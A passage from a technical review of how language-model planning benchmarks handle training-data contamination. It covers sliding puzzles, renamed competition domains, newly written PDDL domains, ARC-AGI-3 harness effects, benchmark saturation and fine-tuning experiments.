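The 8-puzzle, the 3-by-3 version that Schepanowski and Ling used, has 181,440 solvable boards. They think this is enough to make contamination unlikely, though they don't rule it out. But a computer can find a shortest solution for every board with one search backwards from the goal, and a synthetic training set could easily contain them all.

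The 4-by-4 version has about ten trillion solvable boards, so its long puzzles are much safer from contamination. Short puzzles are less safe because far fewer boards lie close to the solved position. From that position the gap has two possible first moves, and after that at most three that don't undo the previous one, so no more than 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 boards lie exactly ten moves from the goal. The shortest puzzles in Cheng and Ling's set come from a pool that small.

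The other pitfall is that adding objects doesn't always make a problem harder, as in the Blocksworld test with capped plans. Müller and colleagues deliberately built such problems in Transport, a delivery domain. Only one package had to move, its destination was one or two roads away, and a vehicle was already beside it, so three or four actions were enough however many other objects the problem contained. GPT-5.4 mini, set to low reasoning effort, still solved more than 75% of these problems as the number of objects rose to 100. On ordinary Transport problems of the same sizes, the share it solved soon fell to nearly zero.

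Testers can avoid this by controlling the length of the shortest plan. Cheng and Ling fixed it exactly. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, accepted each new Blocksworld problem only if its shortest plan was at least as long as the previous one's. But plan length is not the same as difficulty either. In one of their problem sets, the task is to dig a single block out of a tower of up to 1,000 blocks. The plan can run to almost 2,000 actions, but it just repeats the same two, removing the top block and putting it on the table.

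### Sliding puzzles, a year apart

Schepanowski and Ling drew ten 8-puzzle boards from each of five ranges of solution length. They gave all 50 to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had to return all its moves in one list without using tools, and any valid solution counted.

The score depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles when given only the rules, 22% when given three worked examples that tracked the board after every move, and 30% when given three examples of a simple search procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle and Llama solved none, mostly because they made illegal moves.

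GPT-5-Thinking did better when it could continue from its last legal position. Given up to three more attempts, a description of its error and the length of the shortest remaining solution, it solved 68% of the puzzles. Each solved puzzle took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average.

In a final experiment, a program listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the program updated the board. No model solved a single puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to keep track of the board, which is probably too strong. Each request gave the model the current board and its previous move but no record of earlier positions, and a return to any earlier position ended the run. A model that had worked out a good ten-move route had to find it again after every move. Still, the models could at least have avoided undoing their previous move,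 and GPT-5-Thinking looped in every run.

The study is interesting as evidence about contamination mainly because the scores were so low. The 8-puzzle is a standard example in AI textbooks, so the models' training data must have included plenty of material about it. Familiarity with a domain evidently doesn't guarantee success in it. But the study tested only 50 boards in one domain, so it is weak evidence about planning in other domains.

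Cheng and Ling moved to the 4-by-4 board and added up to three fixed cells that no tile can enter. Their main set has 320 boards whose shortest solutions take 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model had three attempts at each board, and the prompt asked for a shortest solution.

| Model | Solved, out of 960 | Shortest possible solutions | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 960 | 26.7% | 8.3 |
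| Claude Fable 5 | 960 | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 960 | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 808 | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 802 | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 576 | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 538 | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The top three models also solved all 80 additional boards that need 50 or 60 moves. GPT-6 Astra's plans for these boards averaged roughly 125 moves, about 71 more than necessary, and every move was legal.

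These boards are easier than random ones in one respect. To know the shortest solution without a long search, Cheng and Ling add up how far each tile is from its place:

h = sum of the distances from each tile's cell to its goal cell

A move shifts one tile by one cell, so it lowers h by at most 1, and every solution needs at least h moves. The test included only boards with a known solution of exactly h moves, which is therefore a shortest solution. On these boards, every tile can reach its place without ever moving farther from it, whereas an ordinary sliding puzzle often requires moving a tile away from its place to let another past. The score of 960 out of 960 is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, even though the board is larger.

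The models did more than exploit this property. A plan in which every move brings a tile closer to its place has exactly h moves, so it is a shortest plan. Nearly three quarters of GPT-6 Astra's plans were longer, so they must have included moves that took a tile further from its place, but they still reached the goal.

A general method, such as putting the tiles in place row by row, would also be expected to solve every board but use more moves than necessary. Such methods are easy to find in print, but Cheng and Ling examined only the models' moves, not their reasoning, so they can't say whether the models used one. The results with blocked cells are slight evidence against a memorised routine, because the familiar puzzle has no blocked cells and the top three models still solved every board that had them. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 66% without blocked cells to 52% with three. The number of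 blocked cells is not a clean measure of difficulty, though, because each one also removes a tile and changes the routes.

### Eight competition domains

A single puzzle can't show how well models plan in general. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) covers eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The study first appeared in November 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and a 2026 revision added newer models. The first version's totals for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ slightly from the revised ones (161 and 142).

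The test has 45 newly generated problems in each domain, with the same spread of sizes as the competition's test set. This makes it far harder than PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems need at most 16 steps. The new problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

The prompt contained the domain and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains (Gripper and Logistics) and a short checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Any valid plan counted, however long. The three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

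Corrêa and colleagues also tested every problem with random names. In the table, the number before the slash is for ordinary names and the number after it is for random ones. Scorpion Maidu was the best planner, and its results are the same with both kinds of names.

| Domain and range of sizes | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 5–477 blocks | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 | 19 / 3 |
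| Childsnack, sandwiches for 4–284 children | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile, robots painting 12–899 tiles | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic, 1–470 elevator passengers | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 | 27 / 14 |
| Rovers, 1–29 planetary rovers | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban, pushing 1–78 boxes | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner, 1–474 spanners for tightening nuts | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 | 38 / 34 |
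| Transport, deliveries with 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 | 16 / 9 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **245 / 231** | **205 / 152** | **157 / 93** |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners, of which DecStar solved 227 and LAMA 204. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 233 with ordinary names and 203 with random ones. OpenAI's models improved very quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones, and GPT-5 solved 205 and 152.

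Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead comes entirely from Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains combined, it solved 156 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the models do best where the plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner works only once. A person sees at once that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. LAMA solved only 15 of these problems, probably because its estimates ignore the facts that actions delete, so a single spanner seems to be enough for all the nuts. The models' advantage here reflects the weakness of this kind of search as much as the strength of the models. The planners usually need only seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

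With this design, it is practically impossible that the training data contains copies of the large problems. Copies of the smallest problems are more likely, since these include Blocksworld with five blocks and Miconic with a single passenger. The design also doesn't remove the models' familiarity with the domains, and the ordinary prompt even gives the domain's name. Google's models show their reasoning, which in Blocksworld often followed the familiar two-stage method. The Blocksworld score therefore shows that the model can carry out a known method at great length, but not that it worked out the method itself.

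Bohnet and colleagues reached a similar point from another direction. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which each goal block sits in a different tower and the lowest one must be on the table. Here a simple procedure gives a shortest plan. It clears whatever is on top of each goal block and then stacks the goal blocks in order:

length of the shortest plan = 2 × (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

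With four goal blocks that each have three blocks on top, the shortest plan takes 2 × 12 + 2 × 3 = 30 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA began to struggle at about 25. Finding these plans takes remarkable bookkeeping but no search. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the simple procedure no longer gave the shortest plan, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The 21% is also hard to reconcile with their statement that the model's successful plans are strictly the shortest possible.

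### Recognising a domain without its names

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and 14 fewer with random names, a drop of about 6%. The number solved fell by 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, so the 6% drop doesn't capture the full effect of renaming.

Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces that it often recognized domains disguised with random strings. For instance, it concluded that one domain was Sokoban from its grid and a rule for pushing things. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

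If Gemini's success came mainly from recalling what it had learned about each domain, renaming should have hurt its performance far more in the four domains it failed to identify, because it would have had no cue for what to recall. The first row of this table adds up Gemini's results for the domains it identified and for those it didn't. The other rows apply the same grouping to other models.

| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
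|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven problems in each group, keeping 93% of its score in the domains it recognised and 95% in those it did not. This is good evidence against recall of the domain as the main explanation.

The comparison is coarse, however. The recognised group's net loss of seven problems combines a fall of seven in Floortile, smaller falls in Blocksworld and Sokoban, and a rise of four in Transport. With one attempt per problem, chance alone can produce changes of this size. Childsnack and Spanner were so easy for Gemini that its scores could have stayed high even if renaming had made planning somewhat harder. Miconic and Rovers are more informative because the model had failed many of their problems before renaming, and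 its combined score on them fell only from 52 to 50.

The older models show a different pattern. GPT-5 lost 41% of its score in the four domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the others, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Blocksworld and Sokoban are among the most written-about planning problems, so these two models may have relied on knowledge that they could retrieve only from the familiar names. Alternatively, names may help more in domains about space, where a reader can infer a lot about what can happen from a word such as "up" or "on". Corrêa and colleagues do not report which domains GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised, so a grouping based on what Gemini recognised may not suit them.

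Some models can do much better when they recognize a renamed domain. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) studies renamings meant to confuse reasoning models. On one task, when the researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to translate the renamed domain back into ordinary terms, it recovered the names and its success rate rose from 60% to 98%. In Blocksworld, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also recovered most of the original meanings, though less reliably. GPT-4 had gained far less from a ready-made dictionary. If recognition helps o4-mini this much, Gemini 3.1 Pro's even losses reflect its greater strength and can't be generalized to all models.

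The comparison also doesn't rule out training on similar problems. A model may have recognised Miconic even if its reasoning trace never mentions it, because traces don't include everything that influences an answer. More importantly, a model can use what it learned from a domain without identifying that domain. If it was trained on thousands of problems about picking things up and dropping them off, it can apply the same routine to a renamed elevator problem.

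Such practice would have been easy to set up with the competition's public generators, a classical planner to supply solutions, and a script to change the names. Google has not published what Gemini 3.1 Pro trained on. The scores in the table could have come from a model that had learned to plan from rules in general, or from one that had trained heavily on these eight domains, sometimes under random names.

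## Domains with new rules: how they are written, tested and kept out of training data

A domain written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. If the model still plans well in that domain, training on the competition domains cannot fully explain its performance. However, some of these domains are less new than intended.

### A small invented domain

The author of a new domain first decides what changes when somebody acts, and picks the names afterwards. Take an invented example, Twin Doors. A robot fetches things in a house whose doors come in pairs. One door of each pair is open and the other is shut. When the robot walks through an open door, that door shuts behind it and the twin opens. The robot can hold one thing at a time. Three actions are enough:

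```
(:action go
  :parameters (?from ?to ?door ?twin)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (joins ?door ?from ?to)
                     (twins ?door ?twin) (open ?door))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)
               (not (open ?door)) (open ?twin)))

(:action take
  :parameters (?item ?room)
  :precondition (and (at ?room) (in ?item ?room) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (not (in ?item ?room)) (not (hand-empty))
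               (holding ?item)))

(:action leave
  :parameters (?item ?room)
  :precondition (and (at ?room) (holding ?item))
  :effect (and (not (holding ?item)) (in ?item ?room)
               (hand-empty)))
```

Now a problem. The house has a hall, a cellar and a study. The robot is in the hall, the lamp is in the cellar, and the goal is to have the lamp in the hall. Door red-1 joins the hall and the cellar, and its twin red-2 joins the cellar and the study. Door blue-1 joins the study and the hall, and its twin blue-2 is a second door between the hall and the cellar. At the start, red-1 and blue-1 are open. This plan works:

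| Step | Action | Open doors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go from hall to cellar through red-1 | red-2, blue-1 |
| 2 | take the lamp | red-2, blue-1 |
| 3 | go from cellar to study through red-2 | red-1, blue-1 |
| 4 | go from study to hall through blue-1 | red-1, blue-2 |
| 5 | leave the lamp in the hall | red-1, blue-2 |

The obvious plan, to fetch the lamp and come straight back, fails at the third step because both doors from the cellar to the hall are shut by then. If the robot starts by going through blue-1, it ends up in the study with both exits shut and can never leave.

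The take and leave actions are exact copies of two actions in Ferry, the competition domain in which a boat carries one car at a time between ports. Here a robot carries a lamp instead. Moving between places is just as common in other domains, but the rule that every move changes which moves are possible later is new. A model trained on Ferry has therefore seen most of what it needs, but the usual routine of going to an object, picking it up and coming back won't reliably work. Paired doors also appear in puzzle games, so the training data may describe something similar even if no PDDL file contains it.

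### Checking the domain before anyone uses it

The first check is to run a classical planner on the problems. The robot can be in any of three rooms, each of the two pairs of doors has two settings, and the lamp is in one of the rooms or in the robot's hand, so the example has at most 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 states. A planner can examine them all and confirm that five actions is the minimum.

The quick estimate from the previous section would not be enough here, because the problem would still pass without the blue doors, even though the robot could never bring the lamp back. In *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues also check for goals that contradict themselves.

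A problem can also be solvable but useless because solving it doesn't depend on the new rule. One way to detect this in Twin Doors is to solve each problem again with every door permanently open. The example then takes four actions instead of five, so the pairing matters. If the two solutions are the same length, the pairing adds no actions, and a model could do well by treating the problem as Ferry.

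The next check is whether the new domain is a known one with different names. Renaming doesn't change how many facts an action deletes or adds. In Twin Doors, the go action deletes two facts and adds two. No action in Ferry does that, so Twin Doors is not a renamed Ferry. A program can compare a new domain with a whole library of known ones, first by counting these facts and then, where the counts agree, by trying to match the names one by one.

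But passing this test doesn't prove that the dynamics are new. Blocksworld, for instance, also exists in a version without a robot arm, in which a single action moves a block. No renaming turns one version into the other, yet anyone who can solve one can solve both. Even adding a fact that no action needs would make the counts differ. Somebody who knows the existing domains still has to read the new one and judge whether its dynamics are new.

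Finally, people should check the English description if the models will read it. "Only one door in each pair can be open" is true of Twin Doors, but it omits the rule that walking through a door switches the pair. A good test is to have someone who has not seen the PDDL solve a few problems from the English alone, and to run their plans through the validator. A failed plan may point to a fault in the wording that researchers would otherwise mistake for a failure of the model.

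### ALPSBench: 24 handwritten domains

Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026), in *ALPSBench*, wrote 24 new domains by hand and set six requirements for them. Each domain must pass a PDDL parser, have at most 40 kinds of fact and 20 actions, and fit within 5,000 tokens. Its names must be clear, which rules out vocabulary like that of Mystery Blocksworld, and it needs problems that have working plans. Its dynamics must also be distinct. Renaming an old domain, which they call "costuming", does not count, although common terms such as "pick-up" may appear.

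The domains are divided into three levels of difficulty, with eight domains in each. In the easy domains, such as Campfire and Laundromat, actions follow a linear sequence in which each prepares for the next. Tantakoun and colleagues acknowledge that these dynamics are typical of many well-known planning domains. The medium domains involve branching paths, resources that run out, or spatial reasoning such as tracking rotation in three dimensions. In the hard domains, such as Watersupply, actions have effects that depend on the circumstances or apply to many objects at once. Few PDDL domains use these features, so training data probably contains few examples of them.

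Firefighter, a medium domain, shows how easily an English description can mislead. Firefighters can enter a place with debris but can't leave until someone picks the debris up, and a firefighter who is carrying debris has to put it down before moving. Taken literally, these rules trap a lone firefighter there permanently, because putting the debris down blocks the way out again. The descriptions of the individual actions may resolve this, but if a model misreads the general summary, the summary's wording is partly to blame.

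ALPSBench tests whether models can write and repair domains, but leaves producing plans to classical planners. In the first task, a model receives a summary of the domain, its types of object and its kinds of fact, and writes the preconditions and effects of each action. It gets up to three rounds of error messages from a syntax checker. The second task has 360 questions about the medium domains, in which the researchers sometimes added, removed or reversed a fact in an action. In the most open version, the model must decide whether there is an error and, if so, identify its type and the fact responsible.

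The table gives results for all nine models. In the two middle columns, the models received only each action's name and parameters. They wrote the actions one at a time and could revise earlier ones. The F1 score combines the share of true preconditions that the model wrote with the share of the preconditions it wrote that were correct.

| Model | Domains that parse | F1 score for preconditions | Open questions fully correct, out of 40 |
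|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 65.5 | 29 |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 68.1 | 30 |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 66.8 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8% | 67.6 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.5% | 47.2 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 68.5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.7% | 63.4 | 22 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7% | 59.7 | 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.8% | 11.1 | 5 |

Correct syntax was evidently much easier than correct rules. The F1 score is a rough measure because an action can be written correctly in more than one way, so Tantakoun and colleagues also compared behaviour. For two problems in each easy and medium domain, a planner produced up to 100 plans under the true rules and up to 100 under the model's rules, and VAL checked each set against the other rules. GPT-5 mini did best, with 5 equivalent domains out of 16. The planner could not handle the PDDL features in the hard domains, so these were tested with a simpler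 comparison, in which gpt-oss-120b came first with agreement on 34.4% of problems. The most common fault was a missing precondition, which allows plans that the true rules forbid.

None of the nine models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A result more relevant to novelty is that adding a one-line description of each action hardly changed the scores (o4-mini's F1 for preconditions went from 68.1 to 68.4), because the models had already inferred much of the content from names such as "light-fire". Requiring clear names makes the test fairer but also lets a model guess many of the rules from common sense. Such a rule may not be very new to the model even if it appears in no PDDL file in the training data.

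### Two new domains in GenePlan

*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) tests planning indirectly, by having GPT-4o write Python programs that solve any problem in a given domain. Over ten generations, the system keeps the programs that produce the shortest plans and has GPT-4o combine and improve them. Six of the eight test domains came mostly from earlier studies. The researchers wrote the other two, Research and Trading, so that some domains could not have been in the training data.

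In the Research domain, people read papers, complete a literature review, run the experiments a project needs and write it up. An advisor can read three papers at once and teach a paper to all their students in one action. These rules don't resemble those of the usual delivery domains, but no action ever deletes a fact, so no action can spoil a later step. A program can therefore have everyone read everything, run every experiment and write every paper, and it will reach the goal if the goal is reachable.

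Research is a new domain, but coverage, the share of problems solved, measures almost nothing about planning in it. A program that GPT-4 wrote with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved all 30 test problems but scored only 0.06 for plan length, where 1 means the shortest plan that any method found. Its plans were therefore very roughly 16 times as long as the shortest ones found. The evolved program scored 0.71. Finding a shortest plan is harder than finding any plan, and a classical planner set to guarantee a shortest plan solved none of the problems in 30 minutes.

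Trading is closer to what models have already learned. People carry resources around a map and deposit them where they are needed. They can also give a resource to someone in the same place or swap one for another. Nothing limits how much a person can carry, so a swap has the same result as two gifts and only saves an action. Gifts and swaps can shorten plans, but on a connected map everyone can deliver their own goods, so the standard delivery routine solves the problems without either.

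The researchers also replaced all the names with generic ones such as "action1" and "predicate1". Two of the eight domains, Research and Trading, were new, so this provided a control that the renaming experiments with GPT-4 lacked. The evolved programs had solved every test problem in all eight domains with the original names, but the system solved none with generic names. GPT-4o can't have memorised plans for Research or Trading, so the loss of meaningful names must have caused the failure in those two domains.

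That result is evidence that a drop in score after renaming isn't always a sign of recall. Because the score fell to zero in every domain, it can't show whether recall made the drop larger in the older ones. The zeros are also a little suspicious, because the system failed even in Heavypack, which can be solved by packing items from heaviest to lightest. The finding may hold only for older models, since the newer ones that Chen and colleagues tested wrote working programs for several domains with meaningless symbols.

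### PlanningBench: new combinations of known constraints

Writing domains by hand is slow. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates planning tasks automatically from real situations such as staff rosters, timetables, delivery routes and emergency response. Twenty professional annotators worked with researchers to sort these into more than 30 task types and collect typical constraints for each. The tasks are in ordinary language, not PDDL, and each has a checklist for verifying the answer.

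For each new task, the generator starts with one to three basic constraints, up to two of medium difficulty and at most one hard one. One model turns them into a problem, a second tries to solve it and a third checks the solution. If the solution passes every check, the system makes harder constraints more likely in the next version by the rule

new weight = old weight × e^(±step), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

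with a minus sign for basic constraints and a plus sign for the others. Suppose the weights for basic, medium and hard are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every step is 0.5. After one solved problem they become about 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29.

This produces a very large number of problems, and any two will rarely share the same set of constraints. Most of the domains are not new, however, because rosters and timetables are everyday tasks with a large literature, and the annotators deliberately collected constraints that real planners use. PlanningBench therefore belongs somewhere between new problems and new rules. Its difficulty also depends on the model that tries the problems during generation. Checking a plan with another language model is less reliable than checking it with VAL.

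Zhao and colleagues intend the generator for training as well as testing. They report that training on its problems improved results on other planning benchmarks. This is a legitimate use, but a model trained on PlanningBench data has practised the task types that the benchmark tests, even if every test problem is new.

### Games whose rules the player has to discover

In all the tests described so far, the prompt contains the rules or a description of them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides neither. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of available inputs, such as directions or clicks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the player gets no information about what the shapes represent, what the inputs do or what completes a level. In the game FT09, for example, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours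 must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to work this out by trying things. Later levels keep the earlier rules and add more.

The score depends on both success and the number of actions. According to *VISTA* (2026), a player gets full credit for finishing a level in as many actions as first-time human players needed, up to 115% for using fewer, and partial credit for using more. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels carry more weight. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human figures come from about 500 members of the public and that people can solve all the games.

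The full set came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on games outside the public set, and in one configuration it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December. The winner of the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. The competition's winning programs can all run offline.

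These top scores depend on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's choices back. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other. OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first.

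In the standard harness, the model had largely lost track of what it had already worked out. Its low score there did not mean that it could not handle new rules, because the games were equally unfamiliar in both harnesses. The high score in the other harness is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules and plan with them. GPT-6 Astra's notes contain short sequences of future moves and its own shorthand for each game's mechanics, which looks much more like modelling and planning than recall. However, OpenAI has not said how much the model trained on the public games or similar ones. Such training could help with the general format even if the hidden games have different rules.

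ARC-AGI-3 also measures more than planning, because a player can fail by misreading the picture, exploring badly or misjudging the goal. *DiG-bench* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using text games and running them both with and without the rules supplied. A model that wins only when given the rules has trouble discovering them. The version with the rules is close to an ordinary planning test in a new domain.

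### Keeping a released domain new

Murray and colleagues print the full PDDL for Research and Trading in their appendix. After publication, the two domains are certain to be new only to models that had already finished training and can't search the web during the test. It therefore helps to record when a domain first became public.

Tantakoun and colleagues plan to keep the correct answers to ALPSBench hidden. The English descriptions are public, while the PDDL files stay on a server that will score submissions automatically. The server was still under development when they described it. This works for testing whether a model can write domains, because the PDDL is the answer. It would not protect a planning test, where the model has to read the rules to plan and the validator needs no answer key. For a planning test, the domain itself has to stay secret until the evaluation.

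ARC-AGI-3 keeps some of its games private. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the 2025 preview, which had three public games for development and three private ones for the final ranking. The full version has 25 public games. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every test sends the private material there, so the set is not perfectly private. Programs that run offline avoid this problem. Even without a leak, developers can learn from repeated scores which changes help on the hidden set.

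The remaining protection is to replace the domains regularly, as the International Planning Competition does and Tantakoun and colleagues propose for ALPSBench. They also plan to place marker strings in the domains and run n-gram tests on new models, which can reveal a leak but not prevent one. Replacement is the most reliable method, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the new domains may be easier. Running a few older models on the new domains gives a common reference point.

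### What it means that private benchmarks saturate too

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, seems to cast doubt on the value of keeping test data secret. It examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and found 29 of them highly saturated. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that developers should not rely on hidden test data alone to keep a benchmark useful.

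It is tempting to infer that contamination hardly matters, since it should affect public benchmarks more. But saturation in this study means that the best models are too close together to rank. For a test with n items, on which the best model scores s₁ and the fifth best scores s₅, the measure is

E = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

saturation = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / E)² )

E is an estimate of the random error in the difference between the two scores. The result is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with that error.

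Saturation can't be used to measure contamination, because it can fall even after a large leak. Suppose the top five models score between 58% and 62% on a 400-item test, which gives a saturation of about 0.94. If the test then leaks and every score rises by 30 points, saturation falls to about 0.84, although the scores have become nearly worthless.

The comparison also covers only 4 private benchmarks, against 56 public ones, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It measures saturation at one point in time, which is not direct evidence that the two kinds saturate at the same speed. The study's closest evidence on contamination is a group of 40 benchmarks with documented problems, which were more saturated than the rest. But those problems include wrong answers, ambiguous questions and other faults as well as contamination, and the benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5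 months against 30.9 for the rest.

The study does support the more modest point that hiding a test's items doesn't keep it difficult. For example, the top score on ARC-AGI-3's private games was nearly perfect about six months after their release. Models can get better at a task without seeing the test, and developers can train on similar material if the type of task is public.

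## Training experiments: what exposure to a domain does to a score

The studies described so far try to infer from a finished model's scores what was in its training data. Researchers can also choose what a model trains on and measure how its score changes. If two copies of a model differ only in whether their training included Blocksworld, the difference between their Blocksworld scores must come from that training. Training experiments therefore provide the strongest causal evidence available on contamination.

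*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines contamination through the same comparison, between a contaminated model and a clean one:

inflation = score of the model trained with the contaminating data − score of the same model trained without it

Nobody outside the company can calculate this for a commercial model, because only one of the two models exists.

Researchers have the most control when they also do the pretraining. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of small models pretrained from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, with a sharp improvement at around 100. Researchers have less control in the planning experiments, because they fine-tune a model that somebody else pretrained. They don't know what was in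 its pretraining data, but that data is the same for every fine-tuned copy of the model, so it can't explain a difference between them.

### Trained domains and untrained ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They generated 4,000 problems in each of ten competition domains, solved them with a classical planner and checked the plans with VAL. This produced 40,000 examples, each consisting of a domain, a problem and a plan. They used 80% of the examples for training and the rest to monitor training.

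After three passes through this material, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. It solved none of 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two competition domains that the researchers had left out of the training. They also found that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward when it started from the untuned model, so that model must have written very few valid plans in the required format. Nearly all of the 82.9% therefore comes from the fine-tuning.

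In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) found the same split about a year earlier, using a larger model and problems written in English instead of PDDL. They also tested plans longer than any in the training data.

| | Belcamino and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen-3-1.7B | Qwen2-7B |
| Training problems | 4,000 in each of 10 domains | 4,000 in each of 8 domains |
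| New problems, trained domains | 82.9% | 99.3% |
| Longer plans, trained domains | not tested | 34.8% |
| Untrained domains | 0% (Rover, Briefcase) | 0% (Hanoi, Storage) |

It is easy to read too much into the high scores in the third row. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* reports a similar figure, 99.2% valid plans on new problems from the training distribution, but its Blocksworld problems have only three to five blocks. At that size, many "new" problems are training problems with the blocks relabelled. Belcamino and colleagues discarded identical examples before splitting their data, but that would not remove relabelled copies.

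Longer plans are a harder test because the model can't reuse a whole plan from training. Huang and colleagues trained on plans of 3 to 16 actions, and the problems in their long test set needed 17 to 32. In Blocksworld the score fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children with and without allergies, it fell only to 66%. Childsnack plans get longer mostly because there are more children to serve, and the order doesn't matter. The model usually handled the allergies correctly and failed because it left some children out.

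Part of the fall occurred because the model tended to write plans of the same length as those in its training data. When Huang and colleagues supplied the first 15 actions of a correct plan, so that the remainder was no longer than the training plans, the score of one version of the model rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. This was still far below its score on ordinary new problems, probably because it is difficult to work out the state that results from 15 actions.

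### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Belcamino and colleagues found that the failed plans in the untrained domains had correct syntax, the right kinds of object for each action, and fairly few precondition violations. But the model went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

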